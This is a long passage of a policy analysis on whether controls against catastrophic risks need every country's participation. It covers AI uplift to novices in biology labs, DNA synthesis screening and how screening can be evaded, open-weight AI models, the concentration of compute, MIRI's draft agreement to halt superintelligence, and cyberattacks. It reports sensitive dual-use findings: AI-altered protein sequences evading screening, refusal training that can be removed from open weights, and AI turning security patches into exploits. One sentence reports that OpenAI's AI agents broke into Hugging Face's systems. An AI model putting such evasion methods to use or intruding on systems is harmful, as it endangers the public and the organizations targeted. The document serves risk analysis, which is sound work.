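The US commission that investigated the September 11 attacks took the same view of havens in its 2004 report. It argued that a complex operation needs time, space to train, and a place where leaders can plan and select recruits. It estimated that between 10,000 and 20,000 fighters passed through camps that bin Laden supported in Afghanistan. The camps let his lieutenants watch many volunteers and pick a few for special tasks.

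Paul Pillar, a former deputy chief of the CIA's counterterrorism centre, disagreed in *Who's Afraid of a Terrorist Haven?* (2009), arguing that the most important preparations for September 11 took place in apartments in Germany, hotel rooms in Spain and flight schools in the United States. A group needs little territory to plan an attack, and recruits can organize themselves over the internet. If Pillar is right, occupying a haven costs a lot of money and only deprives terrorists of something they can do without.

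Lawless places also have drawbacks for terrorists. In *Al-Qa'ida's (Mis)Adventures in the Horn of Africa* (2007), researchers at the US Military Academy's Combating Terrorism Center used captured documents to study al-Qaeda's attempts to establish itself in Somalia in the 1990s. Its men struggled with clan feuds, extortion, high costs and poor transport, much as foreign aid workers and peacekeepers did. Kenya suited them better because it had banks, roads, telephones and targets as well as a weak government.

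The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they are talking about different activities. The hijackers from Hamburg learned to fly in America, but bin Laden chose them for the operation when they visited Afghanistan in late 1999. Camps for thousands of fighters are hard to hide in Germany, but a laboratory for five people is much easier to hide. The laboratory also needs reliable electricity, equipment, suppliers and people with the right training. These were all available in Japan, but few were in Kandahar. For a weapon that takes technical work, the most dangerous gap in coverage may therefore be a part of a rich country where the authorities aren't paying attention.

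This weakens the idea that one lawless state undoes everyone else's precautions, but it also suggests that many rich countries have gaps of their own. Pressing the last government to sign a treaty would not have closed the gap in Tokyo.

### Skill, materials and time

Aum had money and about five years, but lacked skill and probably a working strain. Al-Qaeda had a haven and at least two trained scientists, but ran out of time before it was clear whether they were skilled enough. Its nuclear plans failed because it lacked nuclear material. By answering questions, an AI model could make up for some missing expertise and shorten the work, but it can't supply enriched uranium. Experiments are needed to show how much it helps with work that people normally learn through practice.

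Aum's record suggests that removing a single obstacle wouldn't have been enough. Suppose a group has to get past four obstacles: finding a working strain, growing it, staying healthy and spreading it. If it has a 30 percent chance at each (an invented figure), its overall chance of success is 0.8 percent. Raising its chance at one obstacle to 90 percent increases the overall chance to only 2.4 percent, while raising its chance at all four to 60 percent increases it to 13 percent. An adviser who is moderately useful at every stage is therefore more dangerous than one who solves a single problem almost completely.

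How much a haven helps a group also depends on the group's skill. Suppose the police leave the group alone long enough for two tries in a well-monitored country and ten in a haven. If each try has a 0.8 percent chance of success, the haven raises the group's chance of at least one success from under 2 percent to about 8. If each try has a 13 percent chance, the increase is from 24 percent to 75. This treats each try as independent, while a real group might learn from its failures or give up. But if the pattern is right, extra time does little for attackers who are likely to fail anyway, so the modest harm that havens did in the 1990s is a poor guide to the harm they would do if attackers were more competent.

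## Technical evidence on AI and biological weapons

People most often apply the weakest-link argument to engineered pandemics. Natural pandemics support the argument's first premise, that one successful attempt harms the whole world, since Covid-19 spread from one city to nearly every country. A virus released by human mistake can also spread that far. An influenza strain that appeared in 1977 was almost identical to one from around 1950, and many virologists think it had been kept frozen and then escaped through a vaccine trial or a laboratory accident. It spread around the world but mostly infected people under about 26, because older people were already immune.

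A contagious virus doesn't always reach everybody, though. The SARS virus of 2003 reached more than two dozen countries, yet health officials stopped it within months, without a vaccine, after about 8,000 known cases. Covid-19 spread much more widely, but it didn't harm every country equally. New Zealand closed its borders to most travellers in March 2020 and kept them closed until it had vaccinated most of its people. By the end of 2021 it had about 10 Covid deaths per million people, compared with roughly 2,500 in the United States. Premise 1 is true of some viruses, but even for those, the harm depends partly on what each country does.

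Premise 2 concerns people who would start a pandemic if they could, and nobody can count them. Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both tried to make biological weapons. But nobody is known to have built one from synthetic DNA, according to IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a strategy paper by staff of Sentinel Bio, which funds work on DNA security. Experiments are more useful for estimating how many people would succeed if they tried.

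### What AI adds to a beginner's skill

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest such experiment. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience access to a well-equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. The tasks together modelled the production of a virus from its genetic code, using a harmless virus. Half had only the internet, while the other half could also use the newest AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Nobody taught either group how to do the work.

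Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 27 percent to complete them with AI and 12 percent without it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The result doesn't show that AI was useless. So few people finished that the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. At 21 of the 22 steps Hong and colleagues tracked, a larger share of the AI group got through. In an analysis they hadn't planned, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have hindered people slightly or more than doubled their chances.

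The set-up was also easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Participants didn't have to find premises or buy materials, and they did the tasks separately instead of carrying one project through to the end. But they couldn't ask another person for help, and they had only eight weeks.

AI may have helped so little because laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the feel for a task that people get from practice and can't easily learn from text. The advice may also have been bad. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, said that the models often gave answers that "looked plausible but were wrong", as Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and found frequent errors, but they found that 2026 models gave more accurate advice.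 The reason matters for future risk because each new generation of models can reduce the errors, while a lack of practice may be slow to overcome. It is still unknown whether beginners would do better with the improved advice, because nobody in the reanalysis carried it out in a laboratory.

Beginners gain much more from AI when the work is on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. On a test of 322 hard questions about fixing failed virology experiments, experts averaged 22 percent on the portions they took, and novices with AI scored 28 percent. The latest models scored 55 to 61 percent on their own, so the novices' involvement evidently lowered the score. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit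 more than complete beginners, since they can ask better questions and recognize bad answers. Hong and colleagues could check this for only one task, growing cells, and found no clear evidence that prior biology experience changed how much AI helped. About half of their participants came from biological fields, though none had more than two weeks of practice in the main laboratory techniques.

Other recent results suggest that models remain weaker at practical laboratory decisions. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five AI agents the records of real drug discovery and genomics projects and asked what the laboratory should do next. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 percent of the criteria. One-sentence hints showed that the models often had the necessary knowledge but didn't apply it unprompted. An attacker with some training could supply such hints,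 but a beginner probably couldn't.

In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all tightened their safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background to develop biological weapons, though none of them had shown that a beginner could do it. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small exercise in which participants had five hours to plan how to rebuild a dangerous virus with help from either the company's new model, Beam, or another model, Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither model materially helps novices, but it acknowledged that the sample was too small for statistical significance and that one participant's result was far out of line with the rest. The exercise therefore can't rule out a substantial effect.

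Nobody appears to have published a trial like Hong and colleagues' with 2026 models, though Reflection has begun its own laboratory trials. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares several studies, including two earlier laboratory trials with only eight and ten participants. Sentinel Bio, which helped fund Hong and colleagues' 153-person trial, thinks that trial will more likely than not be the last to find no substantial effect.

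### DNA as a possible indispensable step

An attacker with enough skill still needs materials. Sentinel Bio and its research partners compared more than 200 points at which controls might stop a biological attack, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and judged synthetic DNA the most promising. Almost every way of engineering a dangerous virus requires it. A supplier can also tell from an order who wants the DNA and what it encodes, but would learn very little from an order for pipettes. Because long pieces of DNA are hard to make accurately, only about 200 companies sell them. About a third of these are in China, a quarter in the United States and 11 percent in the European Union.

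There are ways around these companies, so they are not the kind of indispensable step that would let a few countries protect everyone. IFP considers controls on live pathogens comparably important, since someone who already has a virus doesn't need to order its genome. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University makes a similar point about other methods of altering DNA, as 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*.

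According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), private organizations took the first steps towards screening after scientists built poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002. Many large suppliers now belong to a consortium whose members promise to check both the sequence ordered and the customer. Members may still check poorly, and other firms haven't made this promise.

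Screening has performed poorly in published tests. In the best-known one, by Kevin Esvelt's group at MIT, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped pieces of a dangerous virus. Critics have disputed the methods of such tests, but IFP reports that several unpublished studies, developed with help from industry and governments, also found screening too weak to stop a determined buyer. IFP itself had a short fragment of the Ebola genome delivered to a shared office without being asked any questions.

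### What the law required by late 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy requiring everyone who receives federal money for life-science research to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified suppliers. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, these suppliers must check every order above a minimum length with software that NIST, the US standards agency, has verified. They must also verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

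A private laboratory that receives no federal money can still buy from any supplier, and a supplier that sells only to such customers can skip screening. Two bills in Congress could change this. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* summarizes the Senate version, which would have the Commerce Department require gene synthesis companies to screen orders and customers. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter in June in favour of mandatory screening.

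The United States and China together have more than half of the world's suppliers of long DNA, but neither government yet requires all the suppliers under its control to screen orders. China has no mandatory national system, although some of its largest suppliers screen voluntarily, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. By mid-2026 the European Union had included screening in its planned Biotech Act, the British government had named it a priority, and New Zealand had introduced legislation.

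Rules in one country can still affect suppliers elsewhere. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that foreign firms may adopt screening to keep their access to the American market. IFP mentions a German supplier that bought better screening software because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants. This incentive works on firms that want those customers, but it gives little protection against a supplier whose business comes from people who want to avoid questions.

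### One supplier that doesn't screen

DNA is light and easy to post, so an attacker can live in a country with strict rules and order from one without them. This makes premise 4 of the weakest-link argument, that attackers can reach the haven or use it from a distance, easier to satisfy for DNA than for almost anything else. Jason Gammack, who runs a DNA company, writes that "one provider's failure can undermine everyone else's work" (*It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*). His firm pays for checks that some of its competitors skip, so it would gain from a law that bound them too. ChinaTalk also warns that a single lax supplier can defeat screening for everyone.

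IFP rejects this view and aims for screening by 80 percent of suppliers. It argues mainly that attackers don't know which suppliers screen. Sentinel Bio and the biotechnologist Rocco Casagrande modelled a buyer who may give up before ordering, find a supplier that doesn't screen, get past one that does, or get caught and reported. A buyer who is refused but not caught can try again. In the model, raising coverage from 10 to 20 percent achieves almost nothing, but the benefit grows quickly above 50 or 60 percent.

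A simplified version shows how much depends on secrecy. Suppose that screening catches 90 percent of dangerous orders and that half of the refusals lead the police to the buyer. Anyone who escapes tries another supplier at random. If a share s of suppliers screen, the buyer's chance of eventually getting the DNA is

(1 − 0.9s) / (1 − 0.45s)

| Suppliers that screen | Buyer can't tell which ones screen | Buyer knows one that doesn't |
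|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 90% | 100% |
| 50% | 71% | 100% |
| 80% | 44% | 100% |
| All | 18% | no such supplier |

In the middle column, screening by 80 percent of suppliers cuts the buyer's chance of success by more than half, so partial coverage has value. Adding the last fifth of suppliers lowers the chance by another 26 percentage points, which is more than the first fifth does. In the right-hand column, partial coverage is worthless. It would also be worthless in the middle column if refusals never led to an investigation, since a patient buyer would eventually succeed.

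IFP supports its case with LoJack, a hidden car tracker. Car theft fell sharply in cities where fewer than 2 percent of cars had one. But professional thieves steal many cars, and at 2 percent coverage, a thief who steals a hundred has an 87 percent chance of taking at least one with a tracker. Somebody who wants DNA for a weapon may need only a few successful orders. This difference probably explains why 20 percent coverage, ten times the share that worked for cars, brings so little benefit in IFP's own model.

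It may also be hard to keep secret which suppliers screen. IFP warns against publishing lists of them, because attackers could avoid those suppliers. But the new American policy depends on certifying suppliers, and scientists presumably need to know which ones qualify. A supplier without a certificate may still screen, but attackers would have a better idea of which suppliers might not.

IFP's target refers to the share of companies that screen, not the share of synthesis capacity. Firms with about 80 percent of the world's capacity already screen, according to ChinaTalk, but this doesn't mean the target has almost been met. Small firms matter because an attacker's order is so small that a tiny firm can fill it. Even if 80 percent of the roughly 200 suppliers of long DNA screened, 40 would not. Mandatory screening throughout the United States, China and the European Union would cover about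 70 percent of suppliers, so over a third of the rest would have to join to reach the target.

### Machines, short pieces and altered sequences

A laboratory with its own benchtop synthesizer, a machine that prints DNA, doesn't have to order from a supplier. The American policy requires new machines sold to federally funded buyers to refuse any job that approved software hasn't authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. Gronvall points out that many older machines remain in use, and that the policy only encourages manufacturers to take them back. Benchtop synthesizers are still few, and limits on the length of DNA they can make leave them a poor substitute for a commercial supplier, but they are improving. As far as Sentinel Bio can tell, nobody works full-time on securing them.

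The machines could make country-by-country monitoring less useful, because a machine built and sold under strict rules can end up years later in a country with lax ones. Controls built into the machine would move with it, provided its owner couldn't remove them. They would cover the activity everywhere without every government's cooperation, but only on machines whose manufacturers had included them.

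Short pieces of DNA are harder to screen than whole genes because they reveal less about their purpose and up to five times as many firms make them. Esvelt thinks a determined buyer could get around the American policy's minimum length. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian write in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026) that, because of recent laboratory advances, screening gene-length orders is no longer enough by itself. They expect better software to help but acknowledge that DNA screening may become less robust than they had hoped.

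AI can help both attackers and defenders. Researchers found that AI tools from around 2023 could alter the sequences of dangerous proteins so that screening software missed them. The software's developers have since patched it, and in a small experiment with harmless proteins, the altered versions often didn't work reliably. AI can also make screening cheaper. In one study that IFP cites, AI-assisted checks reduced the cost of verifying a customer from $14.04 to $1.18. That removes one excuse for not screening, but it doesn't help with suppliers that don't want to know who their customers are.

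### Protection at the receiving end

If people could protect themselves against any new virus, it would matter much less who ordered what. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made this case in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He wants society to speed up technologies that favour defence over attack, especially ones that don't require a central authority to decide who is dangerous. For pandemics, these include cleaner indoor air, better tests and vaccines. His argument challenges premise 5, that nothing outside the haven stops the attack or contains the harm.

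As with polio vaccination, the share of infections that such defences have to block depends on R, the number of people each patient would otherwise infect. When R is 6, that share is 83 percent. Several measures can reach it together. Three independent measures that each block half of infections would reduce R from 6 to 0.75. Any two of them would reduce it only to 1.5, so the outbreak would keep growing. A country that got R below 1 would be safe from a large epidemic even if its neighbours did nothing.

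The evidence on how close real measures come to this is mixed. A well-fitting N95-type respirator filters out at least 95 percent of test particles, but people have to own one and wear it. *Impact of community masking on COVID-19* (2022) describes a study in which Abaluck and colleagues promoted ordinary masks in Bangladeshi villages during the pandemic. The share of people properly wearing a mask rose from 13 to 42 percent, and symptomatic infections fell by about 9 percent. The effect was small partly because many people still wore no mask, and it is weak evidence of how better masks would perform in a deadlier epidemic.

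Air treatment also looks better in a test room than in daily life. Eadie and colleagues (2022) found that ultraviolet lamps of a type thought safe for occupied rooms reduced airborne bacteria by more than 98 percent in a room-sized chamber. Shoubridge and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized trial of ultraviolet air treatment in Australian care homes and found no clear reduction in respiratory infections on their main measure. Residents also spend time in places without treated air, so stopping an epidemic would probably require lamps in many more rooms.

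Vaccines can be very effective, but they arrive late. Chinese scientists published the genome of the Covid virus in January 2020, and in December Britain authorized the first vaccine to have passed a large trial. Watson and colleagues (2022) estimated that Covid vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in their first year of use. Yet poor countries waited more than two years for adequate coverage, as IFP notes. AI may speed up vaccine design, which is already quick, more than it speeds up trials, manufacturing and distribution.

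Earlier detection would give the other defences more time. Some countries already test sewage and aircraft waste water for new viruses. Without such monitoring, a disease that spreads widely before anyone feels ill would be harder to notice. Suppose an outbreak starts with ten people and doubles every four days. It reaches 1,000 infections after about 27 days and 100,000 after about 53, so detecting it at 1,000 rather than 100,000 gains almost four weeks. That is enough time to hand out stockpiled masks but far too little to develop a vaccine.

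Critics of relying on defence can reply that it may come too late. IFP expects the equipment and vaccines to take years even with help from AI, and presents DNA screening as a way to hold off attacks until they are ready. Defences against airborne viruses would also do little against a germ that spreads through food or attacks crops. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, Buterin himself accepted that defensive technology might not be ready if AI advances very quickly, and considered a temporary worldwide reduction in computing power as a fallback.

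Screening and better defences work well together. If there is one attempt every ten years that would succeed without interference, and good defences are five years away, the risk of a catastrophe before they are ready is 39 percent with no screening. If 80 percent of suppliers screen and buyers can't tell which, the risk falls to about 20 percent in the simplified model. Gronvall likewise calls DNA screening necessary, but only one tool among many, and wants more money for vaccines and hospitals.

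### Which premises AI is changing

AI most directly affects premise 3, that an attacker can complete every step inside one territory. A group in a remote haven used to need specialists from abroad, as al-Qaeda did, and a good enough AI adviser would replace some of them. The laboratory evidence doesn't show that mid-2025 models could fill this role for beginners. Whether 2026 models could do so for people with laboratory training is an open question, and it matters more because those people start much closer to success. The group would also need DNA from a foreign supplier, and better AI wouldn't remove that need.

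AI also strengthens premise 2, even if nobody's motives change, because more people able to build a biological weapon means more potential attempts. Premise 1 depends little on AI so far, since one outbreak of a natural virus can already reach the whole world. AI that designed new viruses might extend this to agents that nobody has any immunity to. Researchers have used an AI model to design working viruses that infect bacteria, which is much easier than designing a virus that could cause a human pandemic.

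Premise 5 is largely true today in the first months of a pandemic with a new and highly contagious virus, except for countries that can isolate themselves or have large stocks of protective equipment. Governments can also do more on their own to make this premise false than any of the others. A country can stockpile respirators or clean the air in its schools without the agreement of the last holdout among DNA suppliers or the government that shelters it.

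## Technical evidence on AI models, computing power and cyberattack

A DNA order is sent by post, so the authorities can intercept it. An AI model is a file, and anyone with a copy and some rented computers can use it. Training one of the best models is much harder, because it takes many scarce chips in buildings that draw as much power as a small city. The kind of gap left by a country or company without rules therefore depends on whether an attacker only needs to use a dangerous model or has to train one.

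### Models that anyone can copy

Most leading AI companies keep their models' weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) on their own computers, and customers send in requests over the internet. The company can filter the requests, ban a customer or withdraw the model. If it publishes the weights, it permanently loses these options, as Britain's AI Security Institute explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). Developers can still train an open-weight model to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often undo that training easily.

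One permissive release therefore makes the model available to attackers in every country. Premise 4 of the weakest-link argument, that attackers can reach the haven or use it from a distance, is then automatically true for whatever help the model gives. The gap is also nearly impossible to close later, because a government that banned the file would have to find every copy.

If several developers publish models of similar ability, restraint by one of them achieves very little. In January 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot published Kimi K2.5, which scores 148.2 on a general index of AI ability kept by the research institute Epoch AI. Two other Chinese companies published similar models within weeks of it. DeepSeek's V3.2, which scores 146.5, came out eight weeks before Kimi K2.5, and Z.ai's GLM-5, which scores 146.6, came out two weeks after it. These differences are well within the index's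 margin of error. If Moonshot had kept its model private, attackers could have used DeepSeek's instead. Among such developers, the most permissive one determines what attackers can get, which is very close to the strict weakest-link rule.

But a model supplies only information, code and the ability to act through a computer. Someone who wants to make a virus still needs DNA, a laboratory and practice. Publishing a model's weights removes one obstacle everywhere, but not the others.

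### How long closed models stay ahead

The most capable models have so far been closed, so careful companies can keep the newest abilities from attackers for a while. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

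AISI measured the lag for hacking. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. The hardest tasks normally require more than ten years' experience. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, published in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a longer test, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model almost seven months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro trailed by five months on the short tasks and did worse on the network test. In 2025 AISI had measured lags of six to ten months.

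The simulated networks had no defenders who could notice and respond, so the results don't show that GLM-5.2 could break into a well-guarded company. AISI also treats the network test as weaker evidence than the short tasks. On the other hand, it made no special effort to get the best out of the open models. They were also cheaper to run. A full attempt at the network cost about $85 with the comparable closed models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

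Other tests also suggest a lag, but their results differ on its length. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed American models. CAISI and its British counterpart, AISI, later tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together. The Decoder reports that it beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models, and that its safeguards didn't stop it from helping with attacks. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the hacking lag at six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3. Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so their numbers don't show whether the gap is growing or shrinking.

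AISI calls the lag a preparation time for defenders, and its value depends on how quickly they work. Suppose they begin as soon as a closed model shows a new ability, and the model's safeguards hold. If they need six months to prepare, a four-month lag shortens the period of danger from six months to two, and a seven-month lag removes it. If they need two years, the same lags still leave 20 or 17 months of danger. Restraint by closed developers is worth most when it comes with a plan for using the time. Theft of a closed model's weights would end the lag early.

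In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, called for urgent action on AI-assisted attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interprets the call as a sign that they believe governments can no longer keep powerful hacking abilities from malicious people. This is true of the abilities that open models already have, but not yet of the newest abilities, which open models take time to match.

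Open models also help defenders. The software platform Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's AI agents broke into its systems in 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week and a hospital can't. The Next Web also reports that the White House's voluntary reviews of new models for hacking risks cover certain closed models and apparently no open ones. The reviews may still protect people during the months before an open model catches up, but they don't address that model's release.

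### Where the computing power is

In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders and colleagues compiled data on 500 large AI computing systems. The United States had about 75 percent of their total performance and China about 15 percent. These shares are rough because the data cover only a tenth to a fifth of the world's AI computing power. The largest system in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips and needed about 300 megawatts of power. The New York Times reported in *The Global A.I. Divide* (2025) that University of Oxford researchers had found specialized AI data centres in only 32 countries.

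Rules in the United States and China alone would cover 1 percent of the world's countries but roughly 90 percent of the computing performance in Pilz and colleagues' data.

Chip-making is even more concentrated. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Its most advanced production lines depend on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and three companies in South Korea and the United States supply most of the fast memory. These companies' governments could make it very hard for an outsider to build a large AI data centre. Advanced chips are therefore a better candidate for an indispensable step than DNA, which about 200 companies sell. They are still an imperfect one, because China makes its own AI chips and smugglers have moved restricted chips across borders.

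Covering 90 percent of the chips would not necessarily remove 90 percent of the danger. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, point out that the number of unmonitored chips matters, not their share of the total. If the world had ten million advanced chips, the last 1 percent would be 100,000, enough to train a very capable model.

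Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that claims a superintelligence built anywhere would kill everyone. They think a site with 100,000 chips is hard to hide and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 chips, and think sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

How much a small hidden site could do depends on progress in training methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of calculations needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. The table applies this trend to xAI's Grok 4, a leading model of July 2025, to show how long an equally capable model would take to train on Nvidia H100 chips running at half their maximum speed. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, but labels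 this estimate speculative.

| Improvement in methods | 100,000 chips | 1,000 chips | 16 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59 days | 16 years | 1,000 years |
| 2 years | 6.5 days | 21 months | 111 years |
| 4 years | 17 hours | 72 days | 12 years |
| 6 years | 2 hours | 8 days | 16 months |

With the original methods, only a very large site could train such a model in a reasonable time, so monitoring a few countries would cover nearly everyone able to train one. After four years of progress at this rate, a site with 1,000 chips could train one in ten weeks. At 2025 prices the chips would cost about $31 million, which almost any government and many companies could afford.

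The trend may not continue, and it affects some dangers more than others. If an AI becomes dangerous at a fixed level of ability, such as being able to guide someone through making a virus, the number of places that could produce one grows every year. If the danger comes from having the most powerful AI in the world, a hidden site with 1,000 chips is much less of a worry as long as others keep training larger models. But in a worldwide halt, the largest projects would stop, and a small secret one could overtake them.

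### MIRI's draft agreement and the countries outside it

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would stop the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades, until people know how to build it safely. They hold the necessity claim, that full safety requires coverage everywhere, and write that a halt "must extend to all countries". Yet they estimate that the United States could gain about six months by pausing alone, the time the nearest Chinese company would need to catch up. A joint pause by the United States and China, with no enforcement elsewhere, might last a couple of years before the next country caught up. These are rough guesses, but they contradict the claim that partial coverage is worthless.

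Their plan also doesn't require every country's consent. The United States and China would lead a coalition and form its initial Executive Council, on the assumption that nearly all other countries would follow. Countries that joined could get security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Taiwan could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

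Countries that stayed out could not buy AI chips or the equipment to make them. Members would be encouraged to help one another's intelligence agencies look for dangerous projects there. If a country pursued such a project anyway, members could impose sanctions and visa bans and appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. Other members would agree not to treat such an attack as aggression. The attacker would have to state its purpose publicly, stop once the threat was gone and take no territory.

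Scher and colleagues contrast this with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which slowed the spread of nuclear weapons but didn't prevent India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea from getting them. That partial success was worth having because one more nuclear-armed country does not by itself end civilization. They think one superintelligence would, so they accept measures that the treaty doesn't contain.

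The legal case for those measures is doubtful. The draft relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which recognizes a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Training a model is not an armed attack, and many international lawyers reject the use of force against a threat that isn't imminent. Bombing a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons could also start the kind of war that Bostrom classes as a Type-2a vulnerability. Scher and colleagues reply that states will defend themselves whatever a treaty says, and that clear rules would deter reckless projects and limit abuse.

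A less obvious weakness is that the strongest right of inspection would be least reliable in China and the United States, the two leading members and the two countries with the most computing power. An inspection at short notice would need the consent of every member of the Executive Council, so either country could block one at home. The draft partly compensates by giving both countries all the information the coalition collects and letting each run its own intelligence effort. It also requires inspectors from both to approve medium-sized training runs.

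The restrictions on research may be the hardest part to enforce. If methods improved threefold every year, the draft's limit of 16 unmonitored chips would have to fall to about five after one year and to less than one after three. Governments would then have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues consider this morally undesirable and perhaps impossible, so they propose banning research that would make training more efficient. The best-known single advance, the transformer design behind most current language models, cut the calculations needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to roughly two years of normal progress.

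They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough to interview and keep in touch with. But they acknowledge that a new approach might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware. Enforcing a ban on such work would be much more like Bostrom's surveillance of everyone than like inspecting data centres, and a single haven for researchers would matter more than a haven for chips.

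Critics also object that the coalition's powers could help authoritarian governments, and that secret projects could defeat it. Scher and colleagues accept both dangers, but reply that an uncontrolled race could leave superintelligence in the hands of ten people or fewer, and that whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would probably notice any large secret project. They also admit there is no political will for the agreement today, so they suggest reaching it in stages. By their own estimates of six months and a couple of years, even an incomplete pause would gain some time, so the early stages would have some value, contrary to the no-value claim.

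### Cyberattack as a test case

A hacker can attack a hospital from another continent, and some countries have long let criminals do so. Ransomware gangs in Russia, for example, have operated for years with little risk of arrest as long as they left Russian targets alone. An attacker can also complete every step without leaving one territory, so cyberattack satisfies premises 3 and 4 of the weakest-link argument better than any other weapon.

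Premise 1, that one success harms the whole world, and premise 5, that nothing outside the haven contains the harm, are usually false for cyberattacks. Most attacks harm one organization and its customers. A company can install updates, keep backups and divide its network into sections even if no foreign police force cooperates. These measures help a lot against gangs abroad, which arrests at home do little to stop.

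The WannaCry attack of May 2017 shows that protection can be local even when an attack is worldwide. The program, which encrypted victims' files and demanded payment, spread by itself to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It used a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier, and computers with the fix were safe from it however many others were infected. Careless owners mostly harmed themselves and people who relied on them, whereas the sea would have flooded everyone on Hirshleifer's island.

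NotPetya, which struck the following month, was harder to contain. The attackers hid it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. Once inside a company's network, it could steal passwords and use them to spread from an unpatched computer to patched ones, so one weak machine could endanger a whole company. The White House estimated the worldwide damage at about $10 billion, though most of the world's companies were unaffected.

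A cyberattack would come closer to a single worldwide catastrophe if it spread through a flaw in software that almost everyone uses or through a supplier's own updates, moved faster than anyone could issue and install a fix, and did damage that backups couldn't repair. The worst targets would be systems that others depend on, such as electricity grids, because even a hospital with secure computers needs power. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers within hours, which gives an idea of how fast an attack could spread. Technicians could repair those machines, though they had to fix many by hand.

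AI makes one of these conditions easier to meet. A software company often publishes the code of a security fix before it sends the finished update to users, and an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. Until the update arrives, even careful users are exposed. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the AI model GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks for six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each, and that the attacks needed only one click from the victim.

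The remedy doesn't require universal participation, though. Firefox's developer can shorten the interval for all its users by releasing updates sooner or by publishing the code of a fix later. Writing a patch is a best-shot good, since one organization can do it for everybody. But each user still has to install it, and those who don't will remain exposed for much longer now that an attack costs so little to develop.

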